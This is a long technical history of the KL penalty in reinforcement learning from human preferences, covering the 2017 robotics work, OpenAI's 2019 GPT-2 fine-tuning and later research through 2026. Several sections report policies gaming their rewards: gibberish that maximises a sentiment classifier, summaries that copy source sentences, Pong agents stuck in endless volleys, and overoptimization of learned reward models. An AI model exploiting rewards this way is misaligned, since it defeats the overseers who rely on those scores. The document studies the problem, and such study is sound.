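Reward models first succeeded in games and simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people choose the better of two short video clips, and used 900 such choices to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Two years later, three of the six researchers, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, joined five others at OpenAI to try the approach on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had pretrained on text from the web. The robots had no pretrained policy to stay close to, so they had not needed a KL penalty for that purpose. The OpenAI group started from a pretrained model and gave three reasons for keeping the fine-tuned policy close to it.

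### Preferences in games and simulated robots

Each clip in the 2017 experiments lasted one or two seconds, and most people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. A reward model learned to score clips so that the difference between two scores predicted which clip people would choose. A one-point lead meant a predicted 73% chance, approximately, that a person would prefer the higher-scoring clip, before allowing for random mistakes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the policy on these scores while people continued to compare new clips.

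With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the task's true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

All the policies started from random weights. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for a while before the policy began to learn, and they used an entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring. With a fixed set of buttons, this bonus amounts to a small KL penalty toward a uniform prior, which was the only prior in these experiments.

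The policies could exploit the reward model even when there was no language to preserve. In one comparison, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human judgments (here simulated) at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the goal, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical volleys. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed, and the OpenAI group later combined this approach with a KL penalty.

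### The 2019 method

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It is a transformer, a network that has direct access to all the earlier tokens instead of carrying a summary of them from step to step. The researchers gave the model two kinds of task. In the style tasks, it continued an excerpt from a novel for 24 tokens, and people rewarded continuations that were positive and happy in one version of the task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the summarisation tasks, it summarised a news article or a Reddit post in up to 75 tokens.

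For each input $x$, a labeler saw four outputs and picked the best. Showing four at once saves reading time, since the labeler has to read the input only once. The reward model $r$ then learned to predict the choice $b$ as

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

For example, if one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the model gives the first a 48% chance of being chosen by labelers. The group had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

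The reward model began as a copy of the language model, because scoring text also requires understanding it, but with a new, random final layer. The policy began as another copy. The group tried to combine the two in one network but gave up because the network overfitted to the reward model's labels, which numbered at most 60,000, while the policy trained on two million samples.

The policy trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that makes several updates from each batch of samples but discourages any large change in probabilities within a batch. Its reward for an output $y$ was

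$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

On average, the second term is the full KL penalty, including its entropy part.

### What changed since Sequence Tutor

The objective is the one that Jaques and colleagues used for melodies and molecules, with β in place of their constant $c$.

The two constants are hard to compare, though, because the rewards were scaled differently. In Sequence Tutor, the people who wrote the reward rules chose the scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the pretrained model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.1, the value they used for news summaries, raising an output's score by one standard deviation multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With β = 0.03, the value for Reddit posts, the factor is about $3\times10^{14}$, so under either penalty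 the reward can greatly change how likely an output is.

The reward had also changed, from rules to human comparisons. A transformer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens replaced the small recurrent network. A policy gradient replaced Q-learning, so the network trained with the penalty also generated the text. Training did not use the melody experiment's discount, so a score for the finished text counted in full for the first token.

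The prior was also slightly narrower than the pretrained model. For the style tasks, the group first trained GPT-2 further on novels. For all tasks, it then lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. The temperature of 0.5 used for news articles squares every probability before rescaling, the same sharpening as at the start of the G model in Sequence Tutor. The policy started from this sharpened model and the penalty pulled it back toward that model, so the penalty did not preserve any variety that the lower temperature had removed.

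When the group kept β fixed, runs that differed only in their random seed could end with quite different divergences from the prior. For some experiments, the group therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β slightly after each batch, raising it if the divergence was above the target and lowering it if the divergence was below.

### Three reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also keeps those outputs close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on, where that model is valid. For the style tasks alone, they also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only how positive or descriptive the text was. The penalty is therefore part of the definition of those tasks, and it would be needed even if the reward model matched the labelers'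 judgments perfectly.

The third reason is close to Sequence Tutor's original motive, and the second to the reason given for the offline chatbots.

The group also ran a mock version of the sentiment task to study the method without the noise of human labels. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers, and its log odds that a text was positive served as the true reward. Much of the evidence for the three reasons comes from this set-up.

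### Gibberish without the penalty

The group trained one policy on the mock reward with no KL penalty, and another with only an entropy bonus. The paper prints two samples from each for three different excerpts. All six samples from the first policy are the same string, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". The second policy's samples vary, but they are also gibberish, and all six contain "Love this ride instantly". Both policies reached an average score of about 8, which means that the classifier gave their text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

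The first policy's output was no longer varied or in English. The entropy bonus restored some variety but not the English, so entropy alone is no substitute for a KL penalty. The paper doesn't include the reverse experiment, with a log-prior reward and no entropy bonus, which would have shown how much the entropy term adds. The best evidence on that question was still REINVENT's sulphur experiment.

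The result also provides little evidence about the second reason, although people often use gibberish of this kind to illustrate it. In the mock task the classifier was the true reward by definition, so the policies had found text that really did score well, and had not left the range of a learned approximation. The problem was the choice of reward, because a classifier trained on reviews does not measure whether a sentence makes sense.

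### Does the reward model stay valid?

The second reason could be tested directly by training a reward model on comparisons, letting policies move increasingly far from the prior, and finding where the learned score diverges from the true reward. The mock task could have been used for this because its true reward was known. The group did measure the true reward of policies trained on learned scores, at a target of 8 nats and with a smaller GPT-2. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, these policies did nearly as well as those trained directly on the true reward, so the learned score was good enough at 8 nats. It remained unknown how quickly the score would become unreliable beyond that distance.

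The experiments with human labelers give some indirect evidence. The group compared offline runs, in which labelers judged only text from the pretrained model, with online runs, in which they also judged text from the changing policy. In the online runs, the group retrained the reward model 19 times and had collected three quarters of the additional labels by the middle of training.

New labels made little or no difference in the style tasks. Labelers preferred the offline sentiment model in 50% of comparisons and the offline descriptive model in 48%. A reward model trained on text from the prior apparently stayed accurate enough when the policies were held at 10 and 6 nats from the prior.

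Collecting labels online did seem to help in summarisation. Labelers preferred the online model to the offline one in 64% of cases for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). This fits the idea that a policy under a weaker penalty had moved to text that the offline reward model scored inaccurately. But the group trained only one model of each kind, and results varied widely between runs. For instance, labelers preferred the Reddit model trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons, which cannot be the effect of having more labels.

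### Reward against divergence

Because the mock reward is known, the group could compare its policies with the best possible ones. The optimum is the tilted distribution, and its average reward can be estimated from the prior's samples. For a given excerpt, one draws many continuations $y_i$ from the prior, gives each a weight $w_i=e^{r(y_i)/\beta}$, and computes

$$\text{reward}\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\text{reward}}{\beta}-\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\Big)$$

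Repeating this for different values of β traces a curve of the highest reward available at each divergence.

The estimate works only near the prior. A typical output of an optimal policy $D$ nats from the prior is roughly $e^D$ times as likely under that policy as under the prior, so it takes on the order of $e^D$ samples from the prior to see one. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20, so the group computed the curve only for smaller divergences. Beyond that range, trained policies continued to earn more reward, but their text became less natural.

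After two million samples, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policies were still well below the curve. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the policies in the rest of the paper are probably some distance from the tilted distribution too. When a policy is below the curve, part of its divergence doesn't increase its reward, and another policy could have reached the same reward while staying closer to the pretrained model.

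A KL target of 10 nats fixes how far the policy moves, but not how much reward it gains by moving that far. The curve also has no point at which the reward begins to fall, because it plots the true reward of the mock task against divergence, so it cannot show a learned reward failing.

### Positive text that still makes sense

The KL target was 10 nats for the human sentiment task and 6 for descriptiveness. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats means that the policy gives its chosen tokens about 1.5 times the probability that the prior gives them, as a geometric average, and 6 nats means about 1.3 times. These changes are modest at each token, but 10 nats amounts to a factor of 22,000 over the whole continuation.

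Labelers preferred the sentiment model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned model in 88% of contexts. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, but its results table lists that figure for descriptiveness.) They also preferred it to a model trained on the mock classifier in 77% of contexts, so a few thousand human comparisons gave a better reward than a ready-made classifier did. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons was at most slightly better.

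These percentages measure style, which is what the labelers had learned to judge. They don't measure coherence, so the evidence for the third reason has to come from the printed samples. Most of the samples make sense. Given a scene in which friends of frightened villagers walk into a police station, the trained model has the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them". Some samples contain slips, such as "He's a good heart man", but none resemble the strings from the policy without a penalty.

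The samples also suggest that the reward reduced variety. Of the nine random continuations printed for this model, seven mention a smile, while none of the nine from the untuned model does. Mentioning a smile is an easy way to make almost any scene in a novel more positive, and the prior already gives it a fair probability, so the penalty allowed the policy to do it repeatedly. Nine samples are too few to measure the loss of variety, but they show how a policy can become repetitive while every sentence remains fluent.

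### The sign-flip bug

A bug provided further evidence that the penalty can keep text fluent whatever the reward favours. The group accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying up their code, so the model optimised for the opposite of what labelers wanted. Because labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

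Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which at first sounds as if it should have made matters worse. The algebra shows how the result could come about. Write $k$ for the log ratio $\log(\pi/p)$, so that the correct reward is $r-\beta k$. Reversing this whole expression gives $-r+\beta k$, which pays the policy for moving away from the prior, and a policy trained on it would soon leave English behind. If the penalty inside the expression has the wrong sign as well, the result is

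$$-(r+\beta k)=-r-\beta k$$

The two errors cancel for the KL penalty but leave the reward reversed. The policy is still penalised for diverging from the prior, and its optimum is the prior multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours the worst-scoring text that still reads like natural language. The paper does not give this algebra, but this interpretation fits the behaviour it describes.

Popular accounts usually leave out the second error. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the incident to a single minus sign. One minus sign would be enough if it reversed only the reward term, but reversing the whole expression would have produced gibberish.

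The penalty thus kept the text coherent, which was the third reason for using it. It did not keep out the unwanted explicit passages, because they are ordinary English with a reasonable probability under a model trained on the web and on novels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended a different safeguard, modeled on the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line. A labeler with a similar cord could have ended the run as soon as the samples turned bad.

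### Summaries that copied the source

The summarisation models trained on 60,000 labels had the KL penalty throughout training. They wrote good English, but they copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

Labelers preferred the reward-trained summaries to those of the untuned model in more than 90% of cases, and to summaries written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The only method that beat the reward-trained summaries was copying the first three sentences of the source, which labelers preferred in 55% of cases for Reddit and 60% for news.

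The table compares four models by how often their summaries repeated the source's first three words and by how many of 30 summaries the researchers themselves judged accurate. The supervised models were trained on human summaries.

| Model | First words copied, Reddit | First words copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 | 6 |
| Reward training | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 | 29 |
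| Supervised | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 | 19 |
| Supervised, then reward training | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 | 20 |

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The copying was also somewhat selective. When a Reddit post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay", the reward-trained model copied the post's first words in only 0.2% of cases. But the untuned model also skipped greetings, so this skill may have come from pretraining.

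Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers had taken a shortcut by checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is accurate. The online runs needed quick answers, which made it hard to catch labelers who checked only for copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that announced the work, gives the simpler explanation that labelers had only been asked to ensure accuracy. The instructions in the paper did ask for more, including that a summary be useful and state the important points, but they gave labelers no reason to mark down copying.

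The group's main evidence for the shortcut is that labelers rated copied sentences above human summaries. This evidence is weaker for Reddit, where the "human summaries" are whatever the poster wrote at the end, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could prefer a copied paragraph to that without taking a shortcut. The result for news articles is stronger evidence. Agreement with the labelers was also low. Two labelers picked the same one of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler did so 38% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time, and chance alone would give 25%.

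### Why the penalty did not prevent copying

If labelers really preferred copied text, the reward model predicted their preferences correctly and the fault was in the labels. In that case, the policy was still in the range where the scores were valid, so the second reason for the penalty did not apply. The third did not apply either, because copied sentences are coherent.

Copying is also cheap in terms of KL divergence. Once a summary has begun to repeat a sentence, a language model finds each following word easy to predict, so the main cost lies in starting to copy more often. The table gives a lower bound for that cost. Sorting outputs into two groups can only reduce a KL divergence, so a rise in copied openings from 10.4% to 77.6% requires at least

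$$0.776\log\frac{0.776}{0.104}+0.224\log\frac{0.224}{0.896}\approx1.25\text{ nats}$$

With β = 0.1, this adds a penalty of 0.125 standard deviations of reward. The actual penalty was certainly higher, because the policy changed in other ways too, but even one ten times as large would be small compared with the gain from writing summaries that labelers strongly preferred. A much larger β could have discouraged the copying, but it would also have held back every other improvement.

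Starting from the supervised model reduced copying much more. After the same kind of reward training, that model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. Both the starting point and presumably the prior had changed, so the result does not show which of them reduced copying. The supervised model repeated first words about as often as the untuned one, which suggests that the probability of copying under the prior does not fully explain the reduction. Labelers preferred the copying model in 80% of cases for Reddit and 74% for news.

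### A concurrent summariser without a KL penalty

In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) also trained summarisers on human judgments, but without a KL penalty, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They started from existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Some of those summaries came from the models of Paulus and colleagues, including the one trained on both ROUGE and a likelihood loss.

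They first checked how well ROUGE identifies good summaries. When ROUGE-2 was used to pick out the good ones among five summaries of the same article, only 41% of its picks were actually good. Their best reward model reached 56% without using a reference summary, and its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.26 for ROUGE-2.

They then used this reward model to train two systems, and in both the policy could do little damage to the language:

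- The first system only selects sentences from the article. Its grammar comes from the journalist, and no reward can change a word of it.
- The second also selects sentences, and then passes them to a separate network that rewrites them. That network had learned from human summaries, and reward training left it untouched.

Böhm and colleagues added some restraints by hand. They gave the first system an extra 0.5 points for each of the article's first three sentences it selected, a value they chose after reading sample summaries. This bonus acts much like a log-prior reward from a model that assigns higher probability to summaries that use the start of an article. The second system had to stop once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the human one.

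No KL penalty kept the policy near its start, and none was needed, because the part of the system that writes was frozen. Freezing it is stricter than penalising its divergence, because it allows no divergence. A year later, Lazaridou and colleagues similarly left their captioning model unchanged and trained only a reranker.

The learned reward improved both systems. Five readers gave the sentence selector an average of 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two systems trained on ROUGE. Three readers gave the rewriting system 2.20 when it was trained on the learned reward and 1.75 when it was trained on ROUGE, although its ROUGE scores were lower with the learned reward. The samples were small (30 and 20 articles), but the differences were statistically significant.

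Freezing the model that writes the summary also leaves its faults uncorrected. In one summary, the boxer Mayweather "has promised to be on time for the fight", but in the article his opponent Pacquiao made the promise after Mayweather turned up late. The reward could train the system to choose different sentences, but not to stop mixing up names.

Ziegler and colleagues describe this work as concurrent and their own as broader and larger in scale. Their policy could write anything, but for news it behaved almost like a sentence selector. The freedom to change every word therefore brought little on this task, but it helped in the style tasks, where there was no source text to copy from.

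### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow the Sequence Tutor paper on melodies and molecules and *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* in using a KL constraint to stop the model from drifting too far. Their learning from comparisons follows Christiano and colleagues. They also cite several of the earlier systems with hand-made or automatic rewards, including MIXER, Google's translator and the summariser of Paulus and colleagues, and quote the Paulus paper's warning that training on ROUGE alone can harm quality.

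"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not cite the control theory work of Todorov or of Kappen's, Rawlik's and Fox's groups, although its formula for the optimal policy is the tilted distribution from that work. It does not cite REINVENT either. KL control seems to have reached OpenAI through Jaques and her colleagues.

The paper also cites none of the research on language drift, including the work of Lewis and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Havrylov and Titov. Researchers at OpenAI may still have read these papers, and the group does refer readers to a survey of reinforcement learning and language. But the paper does not connect its penalty to the language drift research.

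The two lines of research therefore appear to have developed separately. Even Lazaridou and colleagues, who cited the OpenAI paper in 2020, took their KL term from Havrylov and Titov.

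## How the reasons given in 2019 have held up, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI kept the KL penalty in its next projects. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and colleagues used it to train summarisers on human comparisons. In 2022 the company used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. By then other groups had adopted the method, including the penalty, and researchers called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal write in *RL's Razor* (2025) that practitioners used the penalty to stabilise training and prevent reward exploitation, and that the InstructGPT researchers found it also reduced forgetting.

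Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) remarked in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that few people understood why the KL penalty was there. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had wanted it to keep outputs varied, coherent, and within the range where the reward model was accurate. Later work has raised some doubts about each of these reasons.

### Collapse onto a few outputs

If the objective is the average reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. If several outputs tie, it can divide its probability among them in any way, but every other output gets none. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration does not prevent it, because a policy that had tried every possible text would still converge on the best one. Even a reward that matched human preferences perfectly would produce a language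 model that could write only one text, which nobody would want.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarisation, which might seem to need only the best output for each input, because it shows how uncertain the model is. The single most probable translation is also often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution can find a better one.

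With the penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which Korbak and colleagues read as an application of Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence that the reward provides about a text, which is stronger when β is small, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. The objective $J(\pi)$ divided by β is called an evidence lower bound because it can never exceed $\log Z$. Raising this bound is the usual way to approximate a posterior that is too large to compute, and is called variational inference.

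Rawlik and colleagues had already interpreted control problems in Bayesian terms. Korbak and colleagues credited that tradition and claimed that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term rather than the reward maximisation. They argued that maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, while a method called generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's by matching a target distribution.

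Some of their examples are weak support for the first half of this argument. They cite the summariser of Paulus and colleagues, but when trained only on ROUGE, it wrote fragmented summaries because fragments scored well, which was a fault of the reward. They also cite the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained offline, which lost variety even with the KL penalty.

Korbak and colleagues admit that their interpretation does not yet explain why reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing β. But the interpretation does separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, one can sample from the pretrained model and discard unacceptable texts instead of training a policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, still builds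 on the same equivalence.

### When the penalised optimum is itself narrow

If the evidence is strong enough, a posterior can put almost all its probability on a single output. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculated the effect of β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. If two outputs are equally likely under the prior and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other.

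*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the prior does. The proof is correct, but it rules out only complete collapse. An output that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than another still has a nonzero probability, but in practice it will never appear.

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar output has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the prior, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the optimal policy when

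$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{-4.05+5.95}\approx0.13$$

A larger β makes the familiar output more likely than the rarer one, but never by more than the prior's ratio of about 6.7 to 1. As β shrinks, the rarer output becomes the more likely one, and the ratio in its favor grows without limit, reaching 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about ten billion to 1 at β = 0.01.

If two outputs have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay as they were under the prior, whatever the value of β. On the Bayesian reading, this is what the penalty should do. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure, because a correct solution that is a thousand times less likely than another under the prior stays a thousand times less likely. They want every good output to be likely, while Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve the variety of the pretrained model.

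To even out the probabilities, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward of every output above a chosen threshold to

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log p(z)-\log p(y)\big]$$

where $z$ is the good output that is most probable under the prior. With this reward, $p(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$ equals $p(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$ for every good output, so the optimal policy makes them all equally likely. The new term is a log-prior reward with its sign reversed. For good outputs, it cancels the part of the KL penalty that favours familiar text and leaves the part that rewards entropy. The paper reports better and more diverse solutions from both language models and generators of molecules.

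*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and calls weak regularisation an incomplete explanation. Korbak and colleagues identified the same cause but considered the KL penalty a more effective remedy.

### Variety among correct answers

Many recent language models are trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics questions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLVR often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but given many attempts at each problem, the model may solve fewer problems than it did before RLVR.

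Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains this loss of variety with what he calls the filtered model, which is the prior with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Among all policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL divergence from the prior. Average reward alone gives no reason to prefer it, because a policy that repeats one correct answer scores just as well. The KL penalty does favour it. If the prior is right with probability $A$, the tilted distribution is right with probability

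$$\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

and approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. The divergence then approaches $-\log A$, which is only 2.3 nats for a prior that is right 10% of the time.

The formula also shows why the same β has different effects on different models. To be right 90% of the time, a policy needs β = 0.23 if its prior is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if its prior is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy and calculating β from it.

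In theory, a weak penalty gives nearly perfect accuracy and keeps the prior's variety among correct answers. But a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and Dymetman built a small example of this. A policy writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the sequence is correct if the first token equals the last. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first when choosing the third.

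With β = 0.5, the optimised policy still spread its probability over about 19 of the 27 possible sequences. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 barely improved accuracy, since the policy was already right at least 97% of the time, but it removed nearly all the remaining variety.

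Dymetman points out that a policy with the same limitation can come much closer to the filtered model, but the one that minimises KL(filtered model, policy) is right only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. A policy with this limitation therefore had to give up some variety to be accurate, though not as much as it did at β = 0.1. Limited capacity is not the only cause either, because a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed at small β when trained by gradient ascent. Dymetman presents his account of larger models as a qualitative prediction, not a proof.

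Other measures of divergence can preserve more variety, with some loss of accuracy. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences ranging from KL(target, policy) to KL(policy, target). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026) argues, however, that neither direction of the KL penalty stops a policy from abandoning some of its strategies for solving a problem. The argument depends on the texts within each strategy staying much the same while the strategies compete, and its demonstration with rewards uses a network of 24 parameters, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a large model would lose strategies.

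### The penalty as early stopping

In 2019 nobody had measured how far a policy could move from the prior before a learned reward stopped tracking the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgments than people could provide, so they replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They defined its score as the true reward and called it the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

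As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)}$, the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

fitted the gold score well, where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and beyond that point, more training makes the policy worse by the gold standard. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

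This supports the idea that a learned reward is reliable only near the text it was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far a policy had moved from where it started. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early.

Policies with a penalty earned a higher learned score at the same divergence. That fits the theory, because the penalty discourages changes that bring no reward. But their gold scores were not measurably higher, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

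Gao and colleagues warned that the result could depend heavily on the training settings. In the comparison of penalty weights, the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, and a larger model judged outputs in place of humans. Their training algorithm, PPO, also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, even without an explicit penalty. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less exploitation of the reward model than the explicit one.

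The experiments also show that a KL divergence does not have a fixed meaning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ outputs and the reward model picks the best, which gives a divergence of

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

from the original model. This is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence both to improve the gold score and to begin damaging it. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows much more exploitation of the reward under one method than under the other.

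*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from these results that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Stopping this way still requires measuring the divergence from the pretrained model, so that model is needed even when the reward does not depend on it.

Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula of Gao and colleagues fitted their results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long answers did not help and may have made overoptimization worse.

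For problems with checkable answers, however, a program can replace the learned score. The program does not become less accurate as the policy produces unfamiliar text, so this reason for the penalty is much weaker.

### Training without a fixed prior

The remaining reason for the KL penalty was to keep text coherent, and researchers have looked for ways to do this without changing the reward. In 2023, they tried one method on the translation game of Lee and colleagues. It periodically resets the policy to a running average of its own weights, and resets that average to the pretrained model. Seeded iterated learning, by contrast, does not return to a fixed model.

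Some recipes for training reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, drop the KL penalty. DeepSeek trained its model R1 with the GRPO algorithm, which includes the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) modifies GRPO and leaves the penalty out, and *UloRL* (2025) does the same for very long outputs. According to Dymetman, supporters of dropping the penalty consider it unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

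DAPO still limits each update. For every question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but there is no further gain from changing a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range. Like the trust regions of the 2010s, this limits how far the model moves in each step but not how far it moves in total.

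DAPO also trains only on questions for which the group of sampled answers includes both correct and incorrect ones. Once the policy always answers a question correctly, that question no longer changes it. In OpenAI's mock sentiment task in 2019, by contrast, a policy could keep raising its score by writing stranger and stranger text.

### Why policies may stay close anyway

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how much a model forgets when it trains on a right-or-wrong reward with no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For comparison, they trained the same models on supervised examples of each task. They tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

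When the models performed equally well on the new task, the reward-trained ones had kept more of their old abilities than the supervised ones. The supervised language models lost the most when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

The amount of forgetting closely followed KL(prior, policy), measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this more closely in a small network, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

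They also calculated which correct labels would move the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old knowledge only because the policy learns from its own samples, which it was already likely to write.

Dymetman's filtered model makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose we sample many answers from a policy, discard the wrong ones and train the policy to imitate the rest. The training target is then the original policy restricted to correct answers, which is the closest policy to the original that is always right. Supervised examples may come from a distribution much farther from the original policy.

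A policy trained on its own samples can still move far from the prior. OpenAI's 2019 policies also learned from their own samples, and they ended up writing gibberish without the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' result concerns tasks with many equally good solutions, some of them near the starting point. If the highest-scoring solutions are far from the starting point, reward training tends to move the policy toward them.

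Their benchmarks measure abilities rather than readability. Their divergence is computed in the opposite direction from the KL penalty, so it is less sensitive to text that the prior would rarely write.

Evidence from supervised training suggests that an explicit penalty can still be useful. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that a larger KL penalty generally reduced unwanted changes in alignment during supervised fine-tuning, in both model families tested. The penalty pulled the model back toward its starting point whether a change was harmful or beneficial. Reward-trained models changed less, but they also had a KL penalty, so the comparison does not show whether the penalty or learning from their own samples kept them stable.

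A penalty can also be weaker at some tokens than at others. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small language model on simple arithmetic and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected the final answer. Modifying the penalty to allow more exploration at these tokens made training more efficient. Despite its title, the paper supports adjusting the penalty rather than removing it, though its evidence is small-scale.

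### Reasoning that people cannot follow

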